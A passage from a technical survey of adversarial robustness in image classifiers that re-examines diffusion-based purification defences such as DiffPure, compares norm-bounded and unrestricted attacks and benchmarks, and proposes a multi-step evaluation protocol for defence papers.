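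Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, computed exact gradients through DiffPure by storing some intermediate results and recalculating the rest. With 200 PGD iterations and a step size of 1/255, they lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy at L∞ 8/255 from 71.29% to 44.53%. Under the L2 limit of 0.5, the drop was much smaller, from 80.60% to 75.59%. Two other papers that retested DiffPure with full gradients also found lower robust accuracy. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports 55.96%, and *ADBM* (2024), which introduces a rival purifier, reports 45.83%.

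These attacks obeyed the same norm limit as the original evaluation, so DiffPure's 71.29% score was too high even under its own threat model. The cause was a weak attack, which is the older of the two faults in robustness scores and is unrelated to how narrow the norm ball is.

DiffPure's robust accuracy was also lower when retested against StAdv, an attack outside the norm ball. Chen, Dong and colleagues measured 12.89%, compared with the 55.0% originally reported, though they used a different classifier. Adversarially trained networks did worse in their tests, at 3% to 5%.

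The retests also suggest that randomness protects DiffPure less than it first appeared to. Nie and colleagues found that a deterministic sampler cut DiffPure's score from 70.64% to 39.86%, and they attributed the gap to the protection from randomness. Under the stronger attack in *ADBM*, the random sampler scored 45.83% and a deterministic one 41.21%. Most of the original 31-point gap therefore seems to have arisen because the first attack handled random gradients poorly. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also notes the concern that this randomness masks gradients.

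Even code that was supposed to compute exact gradients had errors. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025), in *DiffBreak*, found several:

- A widely used software library rounds the time values of the denoising steps. If the gradient code doesn't round them in the same way, the diffusion network runs at slightly different noise levels when the program computes the gradient.
- Some programs purified copies one at a time, which was so slow that evaluators averaged over too few of them.
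- In guided purifiers such as GDMP, the input also affects the output through the guidance, and the programs ignored that path.

With these errors corrected, ten attack iterations lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in an earlier study. But Chen, Dong and colleagues had already lowered it to 44.53% with more iterations, so the corrections matter most for guided purifiers and for attacks that have to be quick.

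### Random errors and repeated tests

Most of these studies purified each finished adversarial image once and recorded whether the classifier got it right. If the defence is randomised, two images with the same recorded result can have very different chances of being misclassified on another run.

Suppose two purifiers each score 70% in such a test on 100 attacked pictures. The first always fails on the same 30 pictures. The second fails independently on each attempt with probability 0.3, whatever the picture. If an attacker may submit each picture ten times, the first purifier still stops the attack on 70 pictures. The second stops all ten attempts on a given picture with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, so the attacker succeeds with about 97 pictures.

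If the defender purifies eleven copies of each picture and returns the most common label, the first purifier stays at 70%, while the second rises to at least 92% because it rarely fails on six or more of the eleven copies. A single test can't distinguish the two purifiers, though the second is far worse against repeated attempts and far better with a vote.

With DiffPure, the same picture can be classified correctly in one run and wrongly in another. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) purified each CIFAR-10 picture ten times. On unattacked pictures, average accuracy was 90.98%, but only 76.56% of the pictures were classified correctly in all ten runs. Under attack at 8/255, the defence failed on 46.3% of the pictures in some runs but not in others.

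One attack concentrates on purifications that share a weakness, because averaging over all of them can mix conflicting gradients. It cut DiffPure's average accuracy to 42.54%, compared with 52.73% for PGD with ordinary averaging. Only 22.66% of images were classified correctly in all ten runs.

With corrected gradients, Kassis and colleagues lowered this worst-of-ten figure to 17.19% using AutoAttack alone. With a majority vote over the ten copies, the figure was 39.45%. On ImageNet at 4/255, with a WideResNet-50-2 and eight copies per picture, the worst-of-eight figure was 12.11% and the majority-vote figure was 29.69%.

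The worst-of-ten scores probably overstate how often an attacker would succeed by submitting an image ten times. Both studies check the image at every attack iteration and count it as broken if any check fails. With ten purifications in each of 100 iterations, an image is randomly purified up to 1,000 times, and almost a quarter of unattacked images fail at least once in ten purifications. A better estimate would come from purifying the finished image ten more times and comparing the result with ten purifications of the original.

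The worst-of-ten score suits a login system, where an attacker needs only one success in ten attempts, while the average suits a system that classifies each picture once. *Keep It Real* (2025) notes that random errors on otherwise correctly classified images make the attack success rate against a purifier hard to compare with the rate against other defences. It also reports that one successful attack on a diffusion purifier processed only 16 images a day on each high-end graphics card, which explains why test sets are small. The evaluations by Kassis and colleagues used 256 pictures per dataset, so each picture changes the score by about 0.4 percentage points.

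### Transfer between purifiers

An attacker may not need the victim's purifier. In the July 2026 study that found only 5.8% average transfer between adversarially trained classifiers, Wang, Zheng and colleagues also tested transfer between purifiers. They put eight purifiers in front of one undefended ResNet-50 and made every adversarial image using a ninth, a low-compute diffusion purifier that denoises in three steps. Their attack, PGDTransfer, is PGD with gradients averaged over five purifications. The perturbation limit was again ε = 4/255.

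The average success rate was 72.6% for the five diffusion purifiers, and 80.4% when the average also included the ResNet-50 with no purifier, two simple filters and JPEG compression. The table gives error rates in per cent for the five diffusion purifiers. Diff-PGD is the norm-bounded diffusion attack described earlier.

| Attack | DiffPure | MimicDiffusion | ContrastDiff | DCDefense | SSNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
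| No attack | 4.8 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 6.0 | 24.8 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| BPDA | 15.8 | 48.6 | 15.8 | 22.6 | 64.0 |
| Diff-PGD | 49.0 | 64.2 | 44.2 | 50.6 | 75.0 |
| DiffAttack (Kang et al.) | 60.0 | 77.0 | 54.6 | 65.6 | 87.0 |
| PGDTransfer | 63.6 | 80.8 | 58.0 | 69.6 | 91.2 |

Ordinary PGD images hardly affect four of the five purifiers, which made purification look strong. The protection mostly disappears once the attacker optimises through any reasonable diffusion purifier. The low BPDA figures for DiffPure and ContrastDiff also show how much this older approximation could overstate a defence's robustness.

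DiffPure's result in the 2026 test casts particular doubt on its original evaluation. Nie and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 protected by DiffPure on ImageNet, with full access and the same noise level and ε as in the 2026 test. Accuracy fell from 67.79% to 40.93%, so about 60% of the normally correct images were still classified correctly. In the 2026 test, adversarial images made without any access to DiffPure reduced that share to about 38%. The two tests used different photographs, but a transfer attack shouldn't do better than a sound white-box attack.

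In these results, the attacker had the exact ResNet-50 that stood behind every purifier. Only the purifier was new, so the results don't show transfer to an unknown classifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues respond that a shared classifier isn't enough, since images made with a simple averaging filter as the surrogate purifier fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. This shows that the choice of surrogate purifier matters, but not how much of the 63.6% would remain if the defender also used a different classifier.

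### Newer purifiers and combined defences

Recent purifiers include NADD (2026), which amplifies the noise, and DCDefense and SSNI (both 2025), which vary how they apply noise. SSNI adapts the noise to each image. It had the lowest error without an attack and the highest under PGDTransfer. This may be because it alters images less, which would also explain why BPDA works so well against it.

Chen, Dong and colleagues proposed a purifier called likelihood maximisation in the same paper in which they showed DiffPure's weakness. It changes the picture by up to 8/255, moving it towards images to which the diffusion model assigns higher probability. Placed in front of a WideResNet-70-16, it kept accuracy at 71.68% against L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. They attacked it with BPDA, which approximates the gradient, because the exact gradient needed too much memory. To check the approximation, they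 tried both BPDA and exact gradients on a larger defence, simplified to use one purification step instead of five. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 69.92% and 69.53%.

The check didn't carry over to the full purifier. Wang, Fu and colleagues lowered its average accuracy to 16.15%, and even their ordinary PGD baseline lowered it to 17.99%. They did not test the larger defence, which replaces the ordinary classifier with a diffusion model and scored 75.67%, so their result doesn't refute that score.

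MimicDiffusion failed in a similar way. It generates the cleaned picture from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, which was meant to keep the attacker's changes out. Its developers reported 92.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But the guidance is a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which common software doesn't compute by default. Kassis and colleagues included them and found 25.78% accuracy with a majority vote over 128 copies. Accuracy was 2.73% when a single failure among the copies counted as a failure for the picture.

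Another option is to put an adversarially trained classifier behind the purifier. Nie and colleagues reported that this improved robustness, but Wang, Fu and colleagues found little benefit. One adversarially trained network scored 60.0% without purification, but its average accuracy fell to 51.75% behind DiffPure under the most effective of four attacks. That was still about nine points higher than the accuracy of an ordinary classifier behind DiffPure.

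Researchers disagree about where purification fails. Chen, Dong and colleagues observed that a small perturbation survived purification and fooled the classifier, but that attacks didn't make the diffusion model output a different class. Kassis and colleagues argue that the attack steers the diffusion model itself. The gain from a more robust classifier in that comparison supports the first account for norm-bounded attacks, but the two accounts are compatible, because an attacker could steer the diffusion model into leaving a perturbation that fools the classifier.

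Majority voting holds up best in norm-bounded tests, but it fails against attacks without a norm limit. Kassis and colleagues adapted a watermark-removal method that learns a separate smoothing filter for each pixel. The filters make broad, low-frequency changes that the purifier's noise doesn't mask. The attack has no pixel-norm limit but must keep LPIPS within 0.05. Even with voting, it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 0% on three ImageNet classifiers and to about 3% on two CIFAR-10 classifiers. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier behind DiffPure kept 0.78% accuracy.

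The problem here is the narrow threat model. Kassis and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible based on example pictures and an LPIPS threshold from earlier work. LPIPS matched human ratings poorly in SCOOTER, so the evidence for that claim is weaker than the evidence that accuracy fell.

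## Whether failure outside the norm bound counts against a defence

DiffPure's failure under attacks without a norm limit counts against it, because researchers had recommended purification for unseen kinds of attack. Adversarially trained classifiers usually come with a narrower claim, a robust accuracy at one radius in one norm. Critics argue that this score overstates their security:

1. People who use a classifier need the right label for every image whose meaning hasn't changed.
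2. A norm ball contains only some of those images.
3. Attackers can make the others.
4. A norm-bounded score therefore overstates how secure the classifier is.

### What a defence promises

Kollovieh and colleagues include the first premise in their definition of an adversarial example. The classifier must label the original image correctly and the altered image wrongly. An imagined oracle Ω, which returns an image's meaning, must also give the same result for both, so that Ω(x) = Ω(x_adv).

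Defenders reply that they claim robustness only under the stated threat model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent theory of deep learning, makes the norm and the radius part of the robustness specification, though it acknowledges that neither common norm models human perception perfectly. By that standard, failure on an image outside the ball doesn't refute the claim. Croce and colleagues, who run RobustBench, criticise an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for testing defences under threat models they hadn't been trained for. But they also warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use.

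ImageNet-UA has the opposite rule. Developers must not train on the test attacks, because real attackers won't announce their methods in advance. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark, and Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt it for a later version of the paper.

The fair rule depends on what a defence's developers claim, and many claim more than they measure. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes adversarial robustness as stability under imperceptible perturbations and names AutoAttack as the common test. But AutoAttack searches only within a norm ball, and slightly brightening a whole picture can move it outside the ball without anyone noticing. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (November 2026) still defined perturbations by a norm ball and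 described AutoAttack as designed for reliable robustness evaluation.

A classifier's error on a perturbation outside the norm bound does not change its published score for robustness within that bound. The error does count against a claim that the classifier resists imperceptible changes, if the change was imperceptible. It also counts against any general claim of security, if people still see the original object.

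### Images outside the ball

The second premise is hard to dispute. Suppose every image in the ball B belongs to the set S of images that keep their meaning. A classifier that survives every change in S must then survive every change in B, so

robust accuracy on S ≤ robust accuracy on B

The norm-bounded score can't be lower than the accuracy users care about, but this inequality doesn't show how much higher the score is. The inequality can also fail if the norm ball is large enough for an image's meaning to change inside it, because a classifier that never changes its answer is then wrong. Kollovieh and colleagues cite earlier work that found such changes inside a commonly used norm ball. RobustBench's radii are meant to be small enough to avoid them.

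One objection to the third premise is that real attackers have simpler means than diffusion models. Kaufmann and colleagues cite online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their adverts to defeat ad blockers trained on the previous generation of adverts. Kollovieh and colleagues mention stickers on stop signs. Neither trick needs a diffusion model, so a high success rate for NatADiff or ACA isn't evidence that anybody will use either method.

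Even if simple physical changes are a likelier threat than diffusion attacks, that doesn't justify relying on the norm bound. A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, which also takes the image outside a small L∞ ball. A norm-bounded score is therefore no more relevant to such changes than a score against a diffusion attack, and a diffusion attack is at best a rough stand-in for them.

### Why a ball is easier to search

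A better argument for norm balls is that computers can search them well. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. A small change δ raises the loss by about g · δ, and the best choice within an L∞ ball is

δ = ε · sign(g), which raises the loss by about ε · ‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g. With three pixel values, g = (0.5, −2, 0.1) and ε = 0.01, the best change is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01), and the loss rises by about 0.026. Returning to the ball is just as easy, since PGD only has to clip each value.

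Perceptual distances make both operations harder. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, limited a version of LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the internal activations φ they produce in a neural network:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

For a small step, this limit becomes ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η, where J is the matrix of derivatives of φ and η is the step size. The best step then points along (JᵀJ)⁻¹g. For a 224 × 224 colour image, JᵀJ has more than 22 billion entries, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximate the step. They also approximate the projection back onto the permitted set, which has no simple shape.

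Norm-bounded testing also gives some warning when an attack is weak. AutoAttack issues a warning if its black-box component, Square Attack, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues developed this check after examining a defence reported to have 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack had cut that to 18.50%, and running Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one cut it to 7.40%. Certified methods can sometimes prove that no image in the norm ball fools the model.

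ImageNet-UA shows that an attack can have a precise limit without limiting pixels directly. Each of its attacks is a function A that turns a picture and some adjustable numbers δ into an altered picture:

x_adv = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In the Snow attack, δ sets the brightness of individual snowflakes, and in Elastic it sets how far each part of the picture shifts. PGD adjusts δ much as it would adjust pixels, so the search is fast and the permitted set is exactly defined. Kaufmann and colleagues deliberately left out attacks based on generative models, which they consider hard to bound and unstable. This choice partly answers the objection from searchability, but it also means that ImageNet-UA doesn't cover diffusion attacks.

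### No agreed test for "same meaning"

Without a norm bound, someone has to judge whether the perturbed image still means the same thing. No oracle Ω exists to make that judgement, so researchers usually substitute LPIPS, a learned measure of perceptual similarity.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared LPIPS with human judgements. They showed people an original and an attacked picture for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven attacks at three strengths each, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. SCOOTER found much weaker agreement when it compared the two for individual pictures made by one attack. LPIPS can match human judgements closely on average without matching them for each picture, so it may be adequate for setting an attack's overall strength but unreliable for deciding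 whether a particular image is valid.

Croce, Schlarmann and Singh (2025) point out in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (robust) Perceptual Metrics* that distances computed from ordinary network features are themselves vulnerable to adversarial attack. They got a more robust distance by fine-tuning CLIP on attacked images. Even a perfect measure of visibility wouldn't settle whether a failure outside the norm bound counts against a defence, because an obvious change, such as garishly recolouring a lizard, can leave the correct label the same.

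Human labels remain the best test of an image's meaning, but people can't label the image at every step of an optimisation loop that runs for hundreds of steps, so evaluators can only check the images afterwards.

### RobustBench's reasons, and the replies

Croce and colleagues know these criticisms. They chose the L∞ and L2 balls because researchers have studied them most, and they put reliability ahead of coverage when deciding which defences to admit. They also argue that progress on norm-bounded robustness has other benefits, such as better transfer learning and networks that are easier to interpret.

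A further reason is that, among their CIFAR-10 models, those with higher robust accuracy also tended to be more accurate on corrupted pictures and on pictures from other sources. But robust accuracy often rose with ordinary accuracy, which could explain part of the pattern. Those tests also involved no attacker.

Newer evidence suggests that the score tracks something broader. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence. They started from random noise, used gradient ascent until the network was confident, and measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one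 class. Such a network confidently assigns a class to a vast number of images that people would call noise.

Across 18 networks, those with higher norm-bounded robust accuracy had smaller sets, but even the most robust remained far from the human figure. However, robust networks are usually only 60–70% confident on real test images they classify correctly. Inputs that reach the 90% threshold are therefore unusual for them, so the comparison between networks is not quite equal.

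A narrow benchmark also has a practical advantage. If a score had to cover every change that preserves an image's meaning, today's classifiers would probably all score close to zero, and developers would learn little from the ranking about which methods help. This is a good reason to keep the leaderboard, but not to treat it as a measure of security. Croce and colleagues list a broad set of unseen perturbations among the possible additions to RobustBench.

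### Norm-bounded training against unforeseen attacks

The disagreement would matter less if training inside one ball also protected against changes outside it. It does, to a limited degree.

Kang, Sun and colleagues trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They compared each network's accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy that training directly against that attack could achieve. For an attack A at six strengths,

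UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of the network's six accuracies) / (sum of the six best accuracies)

A score of 100 means that a network does as well against an attack as one trained for that attack. The score is averaged over six attacks other than the usual L∞ and L2 ones, including adversarial fog and snow.

| L∞ training radius, in brightness steps | Accuracy without attack | Score against L∞ attacks | Mean score against six unforeseen attacks |
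|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training at radius 4 tripled the unforeseen score. Larger radii, up to 16, kept improving the L∞ score but lowered the unforeseen score. Kang, Sun and colleagues conclude that heavy L∞ training fits one kind of attack at the expense of others. However, the unforeseen score in this experiment peaked at 4/255, the radius RobustBench uses for ImageNet, so this harm may not apply to models on that leaderboard. L2 training did better, with a best score of 50.7.

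The rebuilt benchmark uses full ImageNet and eight attacks, including warping, pixelation, wood-grain patterns and coloured polygons. Its main score is the unweighted average of accuracy across the eight attacks. The last column below gives the lowest of the eight accuracies.

| Network | Training | No attack | L∞ attack, 4/255 | Average of eight attacks | Lowest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
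| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, L∞ 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, L2 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base | Adversarial, L∞ 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| ViT-base | Adversarial, L∞ 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | Ordinary, extra data | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
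| DINOv2, ViT-large | Self-supervised, large scale | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

Adversarial training helps for a given architecture. A ConvNeXt of roughly the same size as the adversarially trained one in the table averages only 9.7% after ordinary training. But DINOv2, which learned from a huge set of unlabelled images without adversarial training, has the highest average, and ConvNeXt-V2-large reaches 19.2% with no L∞ robustness. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that norm-bounded robustness and robustness to unforeseen attacks are correlated but distinct.

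DINOv2's lead may be partly due to weak attacks rather than robustness. A white-box L∞ attack at 4/255 normally reduces an undefended network's accuracy to zero, so DINOv2's 15.3% suggests that PGD worked poorly on it. The eight other attacks also use PGD and may have worked poorly too.

The average also overstates the robustness of every network in the table. An attacker who can choose the method will choose the most effective one, so a network's accuracy against that attacker is at most its lowest figure. For the L2-trained ResNet-50, that figure is 0.3%, while the average is 13.9%.

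### Perceptual adversarial training

If small norm balls are too narrow, a defender can train on a wider set. Laidlaw and colleagues introduced perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which keeps the min-max problem of ordinary adversarial training but replaces the pixel norm with LPIPS. The inner attack may then make any change that keeps the LPIPS distance d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

That inner attack is a fast version of LPA. LPA maximizes the classifier's loss minus a penalty, λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε), which is zero unless the perceptual distance d exceeds the limit ε. The fast version skips the careful tuning of λ and sometimes exceeds the limit, which does little harm in training.

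On the 100-class version of ImageNet, Laidlaw and colleagues compared a PAT network with networks trained in other ways. They used L∞, L2, StAdv, ReColorAdv (which changes colours) and JPEG (which alters the picture in its compressed form) attacks. PAT's training included none of these. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training | No attack | All five at once | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | LPA |
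|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 81.7 | 0.5 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 12.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 0.5 |
| PAT | 72.6 | 32.5 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 2.4 |

"All five at once" counts a picture only if the network resists every attack on it. PAT more than doubles the next best result on this measure because it isn't weak against any one attack, whereas the L2-trained network often fails under StAdv. PAT's ordinary accuracy is 16.5 points lower than the undefended network's, but less than three points lower than the L2-trained network's.

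PAT's lead in average accuracy is smaller than Laidlaw and colleagues report. They give the L2-trained network an average of 31.5% on attacks it hadn't seen, but the four unseen accuracies in their table average 39.2%. They seem to have divided by five instead of four. PAT averages 46.4%, so the correction reduces its lead from about 15 points to seven. PAT also generalises to attacks that its developers didn't choose, but less well. When Kaufmann and colleagues tested it on their own eight attacks, with the same number of classes, it averaged 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best norm-trained network. Adding variation regularisation, which penalises changes in the network's high-level features under attack, raised PAT's average to 29.5%.

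The last column of the table is more troubling. LPA stays within a perceptual limit, as do the attacks PAT trains against, yet it leaves the PAT network with 2.4% accuracy. PAT is meant to offer broader protection than an L∞ defence, but it mostly fails to do so under a direct attack.

### Training on images from diffusion models

Two quite different methods use diffusion models to train classifiers, and only one involves diffusion-made adversarial images.

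One way to use a diffusion model in a defence is to generate ordinary training images, which the trainer then attacks inside a norm ball. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) set new records on RobustBench this way, without additional real photographs. The current CIFAR-10 leader also relies on synthetic images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) added a second use, aligning the classifier's internal features with those of a diffusion model during training, and reported consistent robustness gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

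Training on synthetic images probably helps against unforeseen attacks too. Kaufmann and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on 50 million synthetic images and tested the networks on a CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark. With L∞ training, average accuracy under attack rose from 41.5% to 51.5%, and accuracy without attack rose from 86.1% to 92.4%. The training radius also fell from 8/255 to 4/255, but this is unlikely to explain the gain, because the smaller radius gave the lower average in a related test without synthetic images (37.3% compared with 41.4%).

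Simpler additions can also help. PixMix, which blends training images with complex patterns such as fractals, averaged only 15.0% by itself, but adding it to L∞ training at 4/255 raised the average from 37.3% to 45.1%.

The second method is to train on the adversarial images themselves. Chen, Gao and colleagues argue that AdvDiffuser is suited to this because it can produce an unlimited supply of them, and they report in the abstract that it improves robustness to unseen threat models. Their CIFAR-10 results, described earlier, support this claim for LPA, but the same network was far weaker under an ordinary L∞ attack than a network trained against L2 attacks.

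In *Provable Unrestricted Adversarial Training without Compromise with Generalizability*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) also argue that existing adversarial training can't handle examples built from scratch, and they propose a method meant to cover both these and norm-bounded examples. None of these results shows that a defence can resist strong attacks both inside and outside the norm ball. There is especially little evidence about the leading ImageNet defences, because few studies have tested them against diffusion attacks.

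### An evaluation that a defence paper could run

A defence paper can report results outside the norm bound alongside its norm-bounded score. The tests below use existing methods, and each supports a different conclusion.

1. Choose the pictures. Use the clean-correct subset for the defended classifier and an undefended one of the same design, so that any new errors come from the attack or the processing. The paper should also give accuracy on the whole test set, because this subset leaves out the harder pictures.

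2. Run an adaptive norm-bounded attack. The attack should have the whole defence, including any purifier, and use a method suited to it, with AutoAttack as a minimum. The accuracy left is an upper bound on robust accuracy inside the stated ball. This is the only part of the evaluation that can refute a claim limited to that ball, apart from a transferred image that happens to fall inside it.

3. Run a direct diffusion attack at several strengths. If it fools the classifier on images that people still recognise, the defence doesn't extend to those changes. If it fails, the attack may have been weak, and the paper can't claim robustness to unrestricted attacks in general.

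4. Transfer the diffusion images from at least two surrogates, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, and show them to the undefended classifier as well. Success on the defended classifier means that an attacker could exploit the weakness without access to it. Failure there supports the defence only if the same images fool the undefended classifier. If the transferred images work better than the direct attack at similar strength, the direct attack needs repair.

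5. Run an unrestricted attack without a diffusion model. LPA, a colour attack and the ImageNet-UA attacks are all reasonable choices. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey mainly about language models, include such comparisons in their checklist for judging papers on diffusion attacks. If a colour shift does as much damage as the diffusion attack, the paper has found a weakness to large changes and has no grounds for blaming diffusion in particular.

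6. Measure the regeneration baseline on the same pictures, to estimate how much error the steering adds. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, show why this matters. Purifying unattacked ImageNet pictures lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 8.62% on average, a cost that they say earlier studies typically left out.

7. Ask people to label the images. They should choose from a list that includes "other" and "more than one object", without seeing the intended class, and the set should include original and regenerated pictures as controls. Only images that keep their label count as the classifier's errors. If the paper also claims that the changes are invisible, it needs a separate question about whether the picture looks altered.

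Suppose 700 pictures pass the first step and the direct diffusion attack makes the defended classifier mislabel 350 of them. People find that 60 of those 350 no longer show the original object. The other 290 are errors, so the classifier withstands this attack on at most 410 of the 700 pictures. If the 350 images that did not fool the classifier all still show their original objects, excluding the 60 changed images gives a corrected success rate of 290 out of 640, or 45%. Regenerating the pictures without steering causes 100 errors in 700, or 14%. If people still recognise the objects in those regenerated pictures, steering accounts for about 31 points of the 45.

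Combining results from several attacks requires the same care as the average in ImageNet-UA does. A picture should count as safe only if none of the attacks produced a valid image that fooled the classifier. The paper should report the share of safe pictures alongside the norm-bounded score but separately from it, because some readers care only about robustness within the stated norm bound.

Human labelling is the slowest part, but a random sample is enough. If people label 200 successful images and find that 10% have changed class, the margin of error is about four percentage points. That is precise enough to tell whether a 45% success rate comes mostly from images that have changed class.
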